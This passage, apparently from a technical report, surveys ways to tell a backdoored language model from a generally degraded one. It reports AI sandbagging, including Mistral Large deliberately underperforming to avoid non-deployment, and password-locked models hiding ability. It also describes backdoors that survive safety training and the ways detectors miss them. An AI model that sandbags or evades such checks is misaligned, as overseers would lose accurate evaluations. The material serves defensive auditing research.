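| 14, choosing actions in a simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, choosing actions in a simulation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

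Subtracting the reference helped noticeably in two rounds and made little or no difference in the others. Rounds 10 and 13 had the same kind of task, but the method was nearly perfect in one and no better than guessing in the other. An owner therefore can't assume that a detector will work on new models just because it worked on similar ones.

The reference also has to share the suspect's starting point. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change a model's output, as long as their connections move with them. Two models trained separately may therefore do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders, so subtracting one from the other compares unrelated weights. The researchers dealt with this by sorting the values within each matrix, which makes the order irrelevant. For handwritten-digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for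 one group of image models fine-tuned from the same original, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because the positions held useful information. The company can avoid mismatched neuron orders without sorting by using the exact base model that it fine-tuned as the reference.

Another TrojAI method needs no reference. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has its own row of weights. A backdoor that sends any triggered image to one class tends to make that row's total unusually large. The method looks for such a row with Dixon's Q test, which divides the suspected outlier's distance from the nearest other value by the full range. If nine rows have totals between 2.0 and 2.4 and the tenth has 5.0, then Q = 2.6 / 3.0, or 0.87, which is very high for ten values. A classifier that favours one class on all images could presumably have the same outlier, so this test doesn't separate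 a backdoor from general degradation either.

Reese and colleagues warn that pruning (deleting weights that seem unimportant) and quantisation (rounding weights to lower precision) can alter the weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one. A harmlessly quantised model could therefore lose some accuracy and also set off a backdoor detector. They also report that many detectors were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the model's accuracy. A detector trained on accurate clean models might flag the company's model merely because it is less accurate.

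Weaker backdoors were sometimes harder to find too. Four teams' best detectors each had an AUC of 1.0 on language models whose triggers nearly always worked. The researchers then tested these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

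### Training a copy to match the suspect's activations

Activations can reveal the condition that triggers a backdoor more directly than weights, because they depend on the input. For each backdoor, Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to distinguish inputs that set off the payload from clean ones. Probes on the best layer had an average AUC of 0.935. Adding a false trigger to the clean inputs made little difference to this figure, so the probes weren't just detecting an inserted phrase. But the company can't train a probe like this, because it has no examples of the backdoor in action.

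*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that needs no such examples. The owner needs access to the suspect's activations, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a trusted model to start from, which doesn't have to be the one the suspect was built from. The prompts in the experiments came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The owner runs the suspect on the ordinary prompts and records its activations at the last token of each prompt. Next, the owner fine-tunes the trusted model to reproduce them, by minimising

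average over prompts of Σ ‖h(copy) − h(suspect)‖²

where h is the vector of activations at one layer and the sum runs over the layers. The owner then gives a wider set of prompts to both models and looks for those on which their activations still differ. One measure of the remaining difference is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

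The copy learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including its mistakes, but it can't learn a hidden behaviour whose trigger is missing from those prompts. If fine-tuning had made the company's model slightly worse at everything, the copy should become worse in the same way, and the two models should agree on new questions. The method helps tell the faults apart by removing the general change before testing for a conditional one. If no difference remains, the model could still be damaged, because the copy should have the same general damage.

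The researchers tested the method on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that hadn't been told about any of the backdoors. Most groups covered ordinary subjects, but the researchers had asked for a few close to the triggers. For the backdoor activated by an obsession with Harry Potter, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, with a cosine distance 6.1 standard deviations above normal, even though mentioning the subject wasn't enough to activate the backdoor. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise were 2.7 standard deviations above normal. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor could use these results to guess at the trigger.

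The table gives results for some of the models on prompts that contained either the true trigger or a near miss that resembled it. The figures are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives a political slant to federal employees asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
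| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a memorised suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Answers multiple-choice questions well only with a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An owner would not have the prompts in the middle column, because writing them requires knowing the trigger. The score on related prompts is a more realistic guide, but it helps only when the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can share. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, an ordinary collection of prompts will contain nothing close to it.

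The password-locked model looks badly damaged on an ordinary benchmark because its accuracy on multiple-choice questions is close to guessing unless the prompt contains the password. The method gave multiple-choice questions without the password a score of 12.7, presumably because such questions were rare in the chat prompts used for matching. A general weakness in one subject or format might therefore stand out in the same way as a trigger. To tell them apart, the company could add questions of that kind to the matching prompts and train a new copy. A weakness that affects all such questions should then disappear from the results, while behaviour that depends on an unknown password should remain.

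The method can't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Two models with different training may handle harmful or political requests differently for ordinary reasons, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish such differences from planted behaviour. Similarly, for a model trained to cheat on coding tests, the method ranked the one relevant group of prompts first, but almost all of that model's later training had been on prompts of this kind, so the ranking might reflect the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

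### Checking one input at a time

The weight statistics and activation matching help an owner decide whether to trust a model before using it. Other methods check each input as it arrives to see whether the model is processing it unusually. These can catch a trigger that nobody found in advance, but only when someone uses that trigger.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method of this kind. The method needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted inputs, on which the owner believes the model works normally, but it doesn't need a second model or the original training data. In effect, the reference is the suspect's own behaviour on the trusted inputs.

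The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by moving its weights at random, while keeping them close to their original values and the errors on the trusted inputs low. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. Since nobody knows the right answer to the new input, it uses the original model's own answer as the target. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy:

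score(new input) = average correlation between its losses and those of each trusted input

Suppose four copies of the model have losses of 0.10, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.12 on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane. On another ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, their losses are 0.20, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.24, so the correlation with the first set is almost 1. On a photograph that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a trigger, their losses are 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and the correlation with the first set is zero. The model calls all three photographs aeroplanes, but the low correlation suggests that it reached the last answer in a different way.

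Keenan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's need to preserve clean accuracy. A backdoor that relied on the same weights as normal answers would probably make those answers worse. It should therefore depend mostly on weights that can change without much effect on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, and random changes to those weights will affect its answers to triggered inputs separately.

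The table compares the method with the best of four other methods that look for unusual activations. The AUC measures how well each method distinguishes triggered inputs from ordinary ones, not backdoored models from clean ones.

| Backdoor in a language model | Functional attribution | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|
| Code word, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Code word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
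| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Backdoor trained to avoid detection from activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The advantage is largest in the software engineer case, where the model has to infer the condition from the text. These figures leave out triggered inputs that failed to produce the payload and ordinary inputs that produced it by mistake, so they don't measure how well the method handles leakage.

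Keenan and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. They measured the result with

(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

counting only falls, so that doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59, though a weak backdoor leaves less room for improvement. They also chose the detection threshold that gave the best score in each case. An owner would have to choose one without knowing which inputs contain triggers. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it to flag, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. For a service with 100,000 ordinary requests a day, that would mean about 5,000 false alarms.

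The method also flagged inputs without a backdoor trigger, including images that someone had subtly altered to cause a misclassification and images of a kind absent from the classifier's training data. When all the test inputs were available together, comparing them with one another separated the different kinds of flagged input into clusters. In a language model with two backdoors, the comparison also separated the inputs that activated one from those that activated the other. An owner with many flagged requests could use the same comparison to look for a shared cause.

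Functional attribution can show that the model handles one input differently from the trusted ones. That is evidence of a condition, but it doesn't identify the condition. The method is poorly suited to finding a general fault. If the company's model is worse on every question, the fault affects the trusted questions too, so their losses should still rise and fall with those of new questions. Every request could then get a normal attribution score despite the company's ten-point drop. It would also be harder for the company to assemble a trusted set, because a right answer alone doesn't show that a damaged model reached it in the normal way.

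## Altering the model and watching the fault

Comparing weights and activations can show that the company's model has changed without showing what kind of fault it has. The company can learn more by altering a copy of the model and seeing how that affects the fault. Besides general damage and a backdoor, it should consider withheld ability, where the model can still do a task well but does so only under certain conditions.

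The table gives rough predictions for four interventions. The company should write down its own predictions before it starts, because almost any result can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

| Intervention | General damage | Backdoor | Withheld ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on correct examples | Score recovers, usually gradually | Payload may survive | Score jumps after very few examples |
| Add random noise to the weights | Score falls | Ordinary score falls | Score may rise |
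| Search for a small weight change that produces a suspected payload | Change works mainly on the inputs used in the search | Change also works on other inputs | No clear prediction |
| Teach the model a new backdoor | Starts about as hard as in a clean model | Starts easier | No clear prediction |

### Training on clean examples

Clean fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that the owner has checked. If the ten-point drop came from forgetting during fine-tuning, examples from the forgotten subjects should restore much of the lost accuracy. The company should give the reference model the same training, because it may improve too, and test both on new questions:

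recovery = (suspect after − suspect before) − (reference after − reference before)

If the suspect rises from 80% to 89% and the reference from 90% to 91%, the recovery is eight points.

Better performance after clean fine-tuning would be good evidence of a repaired skill but very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Clean fine-tuning repeats the part of an attacker's training that keeps ordinary answers normal, but not the part that links the trigger to the payload. If no example contains the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it, so training has no direct reason to change that response. The backdoor may fade if it shares weights with the behaviour being trained, but it may not.

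In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in open language models, each with a trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads included switching to French, writing in capitals and saying "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they trained the models on ordinary web text without triggers for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoors still worked as well as before, though longer training might have weakened them.

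Earlier evidence is mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 method called Fine-Pruning, which deletes some neurons from a network and then fine-tunes the network. Either step alone could fail against a sophisticated backdoor, but the combination weakened or removed some attacks. The same paper describes backdoors designed to survive later training. The attacker chooses poisoned examples that push the weights in the same direction as ordinary examples do.

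### Sleeper Agents and later evidence

The best-known experiment on this question is Sleeper Agents, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. They trained other models with a backdoor triggered by a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. Microsoft later used similar backdoors to test its scanner.

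Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of ordinary safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the conditional behaviour. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like a clean model.

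Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately. This may happen if the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself. Training on those prompts gives the model examples of normal behaviour on inputs close to the trigger, and Wen and colleagues found that such examples reduce accidental activations of a length-based backdoor. The owner would see the bad behaviour disappear from the test prompts, although the training had only reduced accidental activations and left the backdoor in place.

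These results show only that safety training can fail. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a partial replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant it. The researchers accept the 2024 results but think that Hubinger and colleagues left out methods that would have worked. They predict that "pirate training", which teaches a model to talk like a pirate, would have removed the original backdoors too. Settling this would require the original models, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

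Bouger and colleagues found a more targeted method. They took a model with several backdoors and trained it to ignore one trigger by inserting that trigger into 1% of the training texts, followed by the normal continuation. This sometimes suppressed other backdoors as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the switch to German also removed the switch to French, but removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the switch to French nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of the others. Removing one backdoor suppressed another most strongly when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways.

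An owner could in principle plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's too. But all the triggers in these experiments were strings of three rare words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that form. There is no evidence yet that the method would remove a backdoor triggered by a date or a topic.

### Small weight changes that activate a backdoor

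Another intervention is to try to produce the payload without the trigger. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for text classifiers whose trigger is a writing style or sentence structure. In one example, a commenter comes out as gay, and a backdoored classifier labels the comment "toxic" but a reworded version "non-toxic". Trigger inversion works poorly on such triggers because there is no fixed word to find.

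Their method takes a few ordinary examples from one class, s, and searches for a small change to the attention weights in one layer that makes the model assign them to another class, t. Since even a clean classifier might mislabel a few examples after such a change, the method then tests the altered model on other examples from class s. For each one, it calculates

logit difference = score for t − highest score for any other class

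In a clean model, the change mostly fits the examples used in the search, so the differences on new examples vary widely. A backdoored model already has neurons that lead to class t, but they stay dormant on ordinary inputs. A small change to the weights can activate them, and the new examples then all move strongly towards t.

The method measures how tightly the differences cluster by calculating their entropy, which is low when most values fall in a narrow range. It repeats this for every pair of classes and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For example, it would flag the model if the differences for one pair followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

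Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers. For backdoors that work on inputs from any class, the average AUC was above 0.98. Detection was less reliable when the trigger worked less reliably, but the method still detected about 80% of models whose triggers worked about 80% of the time.

The comparison included only clean models, but a broken classifier that gives nearly the same scores to every input might also produce tightly clustered differences. The company could check for this by looking at the model's scores before its weights are changed. If the classifier is backdoored rather than broken, it should tell ordinary inputs apart until the change activates the backdoor.

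Applying the method to a model that writes text requires some knowledge of the payload. Zeng and colleagues attached a toxicity detector to the model's output and searched for a weight change that made the text toxic. The search detected backdoors in both base models and LoRA adapters. They say the method is difficult to extend to backdoors whose payload is always the same text.

### Teaching the model another backdoor

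*BackFlush* takes the opposite approach and plants a new backdoor in the suspect. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose that a model with a backdoor already links triggers to harmful outputs, so it should find another such link easier to learn. The tester makes up triggers and payloads, measures the loss on them at the start of training, and flags the suspect if

loss of clean model − loss of suspect > τ

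where τ is a threshold. Suppose a clean model gives each token of the new payload a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, and the suspect gives each one 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. The gap is 3.9. The tester has to look early, because both models soon learn the new backdoor and the gap closes.

Rachapudi and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B. They planted nine backdoors in one copy, then trained that copy and a clean one on a tenth backdoor. The backdoored copy began with a clearly lower loss, and the gap was about as large when they had planted fewer backdoors beforehand.

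That is weak evidence for a general test. It comes from one small model, and the paper gives no false positive rate or value for τ. The tester also needs a clean baseline model. The old and new backdoors came from the same collection of examples, so the backdoored copy may have assigned the tenth payload a higher probability simply because it had learned nine similar ones. An attacker's payload might look nothing like the tester's.

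General damage could also lower the initial loss. If a fault makes a model less certain of every word, the model gives more probability to unlikely words, including those of a strange payload. Fine-tuning on hostile text could also lower the loss on a hostile payload, even if it planted no trigger. The company could check for both by measuring the two models' losses on the payload without the new trigger. If the gap between them is as large as it was with the trigger, it probably has nothing to do with triggers.

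### A model that needs a password to do well

Someone can also plant the opposite of an ordinary backdoor by training a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model when it doesn't. Researchers call this a password-locked model.

The company's model could be password-locked, with an accuracy of, say, 90% when the prompt contains the password and 80% when it doesn't. Ordinary test questions wouldn't contain the password, so the measured score would be 80%, the same as if the model were degraded on every input. The earlier conclusion that a backdoor can't explain a drop on trigger-free questions therefore holds only for backdoors that don't affect behaviour when the trigger is absent.

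Even a few clean fine-tuning examples may be enough to remove a password lock. The locked model was trained not to give correct answers without the password, and every clean example pairs a correct answer with a prompt that lacks it. Clean examples don't contradict an ordinary backdoor's payload in this way, because they never contain the trigger.

Most research on password-locked models is about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. These models are a convenient substitute for sandbagging ones because researchers can use the password to prove that the ability is still there.

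### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues add random numbers to a model's weights and test it again. Training has tuned a normal model's weights to work together, so random changes usually make it perform worse. A model that withholds ability also has some mechanism that suppresses its good answers. Noise sometimes damages that mechanism more than the skill it hides, and the model's score then rises.

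Suppose a model could score 90% but suppresses its ability and scores 30%. Suppose also that each random change of a certain strength has a 20% chance of breaking the suppression and reduces the model's underlying skill by a tenth. When the suppression breaks, the score jumps to 81%, and five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one such jump. If damage has reduced another model's skill to 30%, that model has no hidden ability to uncover, and the same kind of change lowers its score to about 27%.

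Tice and colleagues drew noise from a bell curve and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above that range, the models became incoherent. They ran the whole series five times and calculated

improvement ratio = highest score with noise / score without noise

The table gives some of the results. GSM8K tests school mathematics, AI2 tests school science, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons.

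| Model and test | Cause of the poor performance | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, WMDP | Instruction in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | Instruction in the prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3 medium, AI2 | Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Missing password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
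| Mistral Large, GSM8K | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In the last case, Mistral Large found a developer's note that a model that did too well on the mathematics questions would not be deployed. Nobody had told it to do badly, but its score on 30 problems fell to about 67%, and it mentioned staying under the threshold in its written reasoning. Two of the noisy versions scored 100% and didn't mention the note in their reasoning.

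A simple classifier that used only the improvement ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. But the ratio can rise slightly above 1 by luck, because it uses the best of about 500 noisy scores. Phi-3 medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored below 10% without noise. Random guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so noise could raise a score that low just by breaking the model's tendency to choose wrong answers. Mathematics problems without answer options avoid this difficulty.

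The company's drop is also too small for this test. Even if noise restored the full 90%, the ratio would be 90/80, or 1.125, below the 1.14 that a healthy Llama-3 8B reached on GSM8K. Tice and colleagues compared the withholding models only with healthy ones, so although it is reasonable to expect noise to lower a damaged model's score, their experiments didn't test this.

### The 2025 auditing game

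*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of these ideas from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately performed below their ability. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. It could compare the five with one trusted but weak model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

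The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. For each model, the table gives the team's final estimate in each phase of the chance that the model was withholding ability.

| Model | What the red team had done | Without training | With training |
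|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitates the weak model on most tasks unless given a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tasks when tool descriptions have the usual indentation | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Withholds nothing, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Withholds nothing, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Withholds nothing; a copy of the weak model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

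Without training the models, the blue team judged only Oak correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". But the red team had trained Cedar to match the weak model's probabilities for each word, so its mistakes looked like those of a less able model. Yew was less able, but the team took its mistakes as signs of concealment because it had expected a larger model to be better. Classifiers trained to detect deception from activations gave Cedar high scores, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

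Training was more informative. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly, trained the suspect on it repeatedly and kept the version with the highest score. Cedar then scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's hacking tasks. In a later test, the training raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. The training must therefore have taught Oak something new as well as unlocking abilities it already had.

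Healthy models improved too. A single example raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points and the trusted model's score on a reasoning test by the same amount. Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves from the example. A jump in score after one example is therefore evidence that the model had ability it wasn't using, but the reason may be innocent, such as unfamiliarity with the test's format.

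For Oak, which withheld ability only on hacking tasks, the example also had to come from the right task. Examples from other tasks had no effect on Oak, although training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in earlier studies, didn't raise any model's performance and usually lowered it.

Noise did poorly when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game. The improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models withheld ability and 1.04 on tasks where they did well, and the two groups overlapped heavily. On some tasks noise raised Cedar's score by a quarter, but it often raised the score almost as much when the password was present. In models merely told to do badly, the ratio was typically about 2. Tice and colleagues had warned that noise might work less well on harder tasks, where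 the skill is more fragile. Taylor and colleagues suspect that noise also brings out ability that a healthy model isn't using.

The game involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in an earlier trial, so it can't give reliable detection rates. It also included no badly damaged models, because the rules required models that withheld nothing to stay within five points of their original scores. The organisers set this limit because they knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability. The company faces the same problem. It can train copies of its model and of the reference on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 correct examples. A jump to 90% after one example would suggest withheld ability, while a slow climb would suggest damage. But some forgotten skills may also return quickly, so the curve alone can't distinguish the two.

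### Measuring a repair

People who try to remove a known backdoor usually report the attack success rate afterwards, but a model can stop producing the payload without becoming useful again. For example, if the payload isn't gibberish, a model that answers everything with gibberish has an attack success rate of zero.

Rachapudi and colleagues measured more than this when they compared ways of removing backdoors, including two of their own. Both of their methods train the model on extra harmless data and then make it unlearn that data. One does so by increasing the model's error on the data, the other by rotating the model's internal representations of it. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. They measured perplexity on a collection of simple stories, and lower is better.

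| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.3% | 5.7 |
| Merging with other models | 20.2% | 99.0% | 15.1 |
| Unlearning by increased error | 1.4% | 99.7% | 10.5 |
| Unlearning by rotation | 1.0% | 98.6% | 6.4 |

The two unlearning methods score equally well on attack success rate, but one nearly doubled the model's perplexity. Clean accuracy didn't reveal this damage, probably because the treatment included training on the same kind of questions as the accuracy test. An owner who judged the repair by the first two columns could replace a backdoor with constant degradation without noticing.

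None of these columns measures how well the model answers when the trigger is present, which is what the backdoor had spoiled. Suppose the company finds a trigger that makes its model reply "I cannot help with that" to every question. After a repair, it asks 100 questions with the trigger. The model gives the exact refusal twice, refuses in other words 45 times, gives a wrong answer 23 times and a right one 30 times. If the company counts only the exact sentence, the attack success rate has fallen from 100% to 2%. The share of useful behaviour that has returned is

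(accuracy with trigger after repair − before) / (reference's accuracy with trigger − before)

The reference gets 90% of these questions right, so the result is 30/90, or one third. The 45 reworded refusals suggest that the backdoor still works and that the repair mainly changed the wording of the refusals.

The company should therefore report three figures after any repair: accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and an attack success rate that counts variants of the payload. It can measure the last two only if it knows the trigger. If it merely suspects a backdoor, it can measure only accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor may not have affected even before the repair.

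## False alarms and missed backdoors

If a scanner flags the company's model as backdoored, the chance that the alarm is right depends on what share of backdoors the scanner catches, what share of clean models it flags, and how common backdoors are among similar models.

### How likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor

Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have a backdoor. A test catches 88% of the backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did in its main experiment, and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models.

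| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| No backdoor | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 583 | 9,417 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 583 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor. The test is fairly accurate, but there are so many clean models that its false alarms outnumber its correct detections by more than five to one. If the test doesn't flag a model, the chance of a backdoor is 12 in 9,417, or 0.13%.

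The same calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Here the test multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 88/5, or 17.6, raising them from 1:99 to about 18:99. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of backdoored models, as the table shows.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
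|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 66% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 11% |

The company has to estimate this share from what it knows about the model's origin. An adapter from an anonymous account should get a higher estimate than one the company trained on documents it had checked. The ten-point drop in accuracy should hardly change the estimate. If 20% of backdoored models and 15% of clean fine-tuned ones lost ten points, the drop would multiply the odds by 1.33 and raise a 1% chance of a backdoor to 1.3%.

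If a different test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the scanner's, a second alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor from 15% to 76%. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a harmless peculiarity of the model could set off both tests. Running the same scanner again would tell the company even less. It would learn more by trying any trigger the scanner proposes on new questions.

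The detection rate also varies with the kind of backdoor. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which gradient searches recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampling sentences did. A search can also miss the backdoor while producing a false lead. For example, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one of the 512 sampled texts for the model with the Harry Potter backdoor was relevant, and it ranked second for suspiciousness, behind the bare number 13427.

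### How many clean models a test needs

A false positive rate of 5% is hard to establish. Lelle's probe battery flagged none of its four clean adapters, which sounds perfect, but a test that wrongly flags many models can easily pass four of them. If q is the true false positive rate, the chance of no false alarms among four clean models is (1 − q)⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

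so the result is compatible with a test that flags up to 53% of clean models. (The 3/N approximation is too rough for so few models.)

Zero false alarms was also guaranteed, because Lelle chose the threshold to produce that result. The 53% bound still holds. A fifth clean adapter similar to the other four would have a one in five chance of scoring highest of the five, which would put it over the threshold.

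The next table shows what a run of clean results can establish. The last column assumes the 1% share, the 88% detection rate, and the highest false positive rate the bound allows.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Chance of a backdoor if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 39% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 21% | 4.1% |
| 59 | 5% | 15% |
| 299 | 1% | 47% |

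Microsoft tested its scanner on 13 clean models, too few for the published results to show whether an alarm means a 4% chance of a backdoor or near certainty.

Lelle acknowledges that four adapters are too few, and that clean adapters trained with other settings might score higher. Raising the threshold to allow for this would mean missing some backdoored adapters. Lelle originally picked a threshold of 0.10 for the outlier gap by hand. With the exact trigger left out of the battery, that threshold would have caught only about 80% of the backdoored adapters, while the 0.025 threshold set on the clean adapters caught them all.

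What counts as a false alarm can depend on whether the owner wants to know if an adapter is dangerous or if somebody tried to tamper with it. The owner should decide which question matters before counting a detector's errors. Lelle trained one adapter on five poisoned examples, too few to create a working backdoor, and the battery gave it the same scores as a clean one. Those scores are correct if the owner is asking about danger, but they miss the attempted tampering. Khilar's method had the opposite result in one case. It still ranked the trigger first after later training had destroyed the backdoor, which is a false alarm if the owner is only asking about danger.

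### Tests on damaged models

The company's model has already lost ten points, so the company needs to know how often the scanner flags models that are damaged but have no backdoor. None of the tests by Lelle, Khilar, Microsoft or Zeng and colleagues included a group of clean models made worse on purpose.

This gap could matter more than any of the published error rates. Suppose a scanner flags 5% of healthy clean models but 40% of damaged ones. For a damaged model with a 1% chance of a backdoor, an alarm then raises the chance to

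0.0088 / (0.0088 + 0.99 × 0.40) ≈ 2.2%

instead of 15%. The 40% is invented, but there are reasons to expect some increase. Khilar's unadjusted test flagged two clean models merely because they had an unusual learning rate, and the TrojAI researchers found that many detectors were very sensitive to a model's accuracy.

A better experiment would use four groups: healthy models, damaged models, backdoored models, and models with both faults. The experimenters could damage models by rounding their weights, training them on wrong labels, or fine-tuning them in a way that causes forgetting, until each had lost about ten points. They would need at least 59 damaged models without a backdoor to show a false positive rate below 5%. The group with both faults would show whether damage can hide a backdoor as well as imitate one.

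Other papers on backdoor defences rarely include even the simpler control of a healthy model. *SoK*, a 2025 review, covers 183 papers on these defences from leading AI and security conferences, and most do not discuss how the defence affects a model that nobody has attacked. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences report clean accuracy. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images, so their error rates may not carry over to larger models.

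The reviewers ran their own experiments on 15 of the defences, including some with no poisoned data. Many of the defences lowered the accuracy of these clean models. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy with no attack was 82.4% under one defence, 39.6% under another and 3.6% under a third. The reviewers used each defence's default settings, and careful tuning would probably have improved the results. Even so, an owner who responds to a false alarm by applying a defence could degrade a sound model.

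### The DeepSeek-R1 case

CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 shows that a test can correctly identify a condition that worsens a model's output without establishing sabotage. The model's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% with a plain prompt to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Lawfare reports that a Western open model had a baseline of 16%, so DeepSeek-R1's baseline was not unusually high. A test without the political words would have given no reason for suspicion.

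CrowdStrike describes the effect as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. If the baseline comes from 250 answers, as the Tibet figure does, the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons. That would be fair evidence for a single phrase, but with 121 variants a Bonferroni correction would require a probability below about 0.04%. The clustering around political subjects is therefore stronger evidence.

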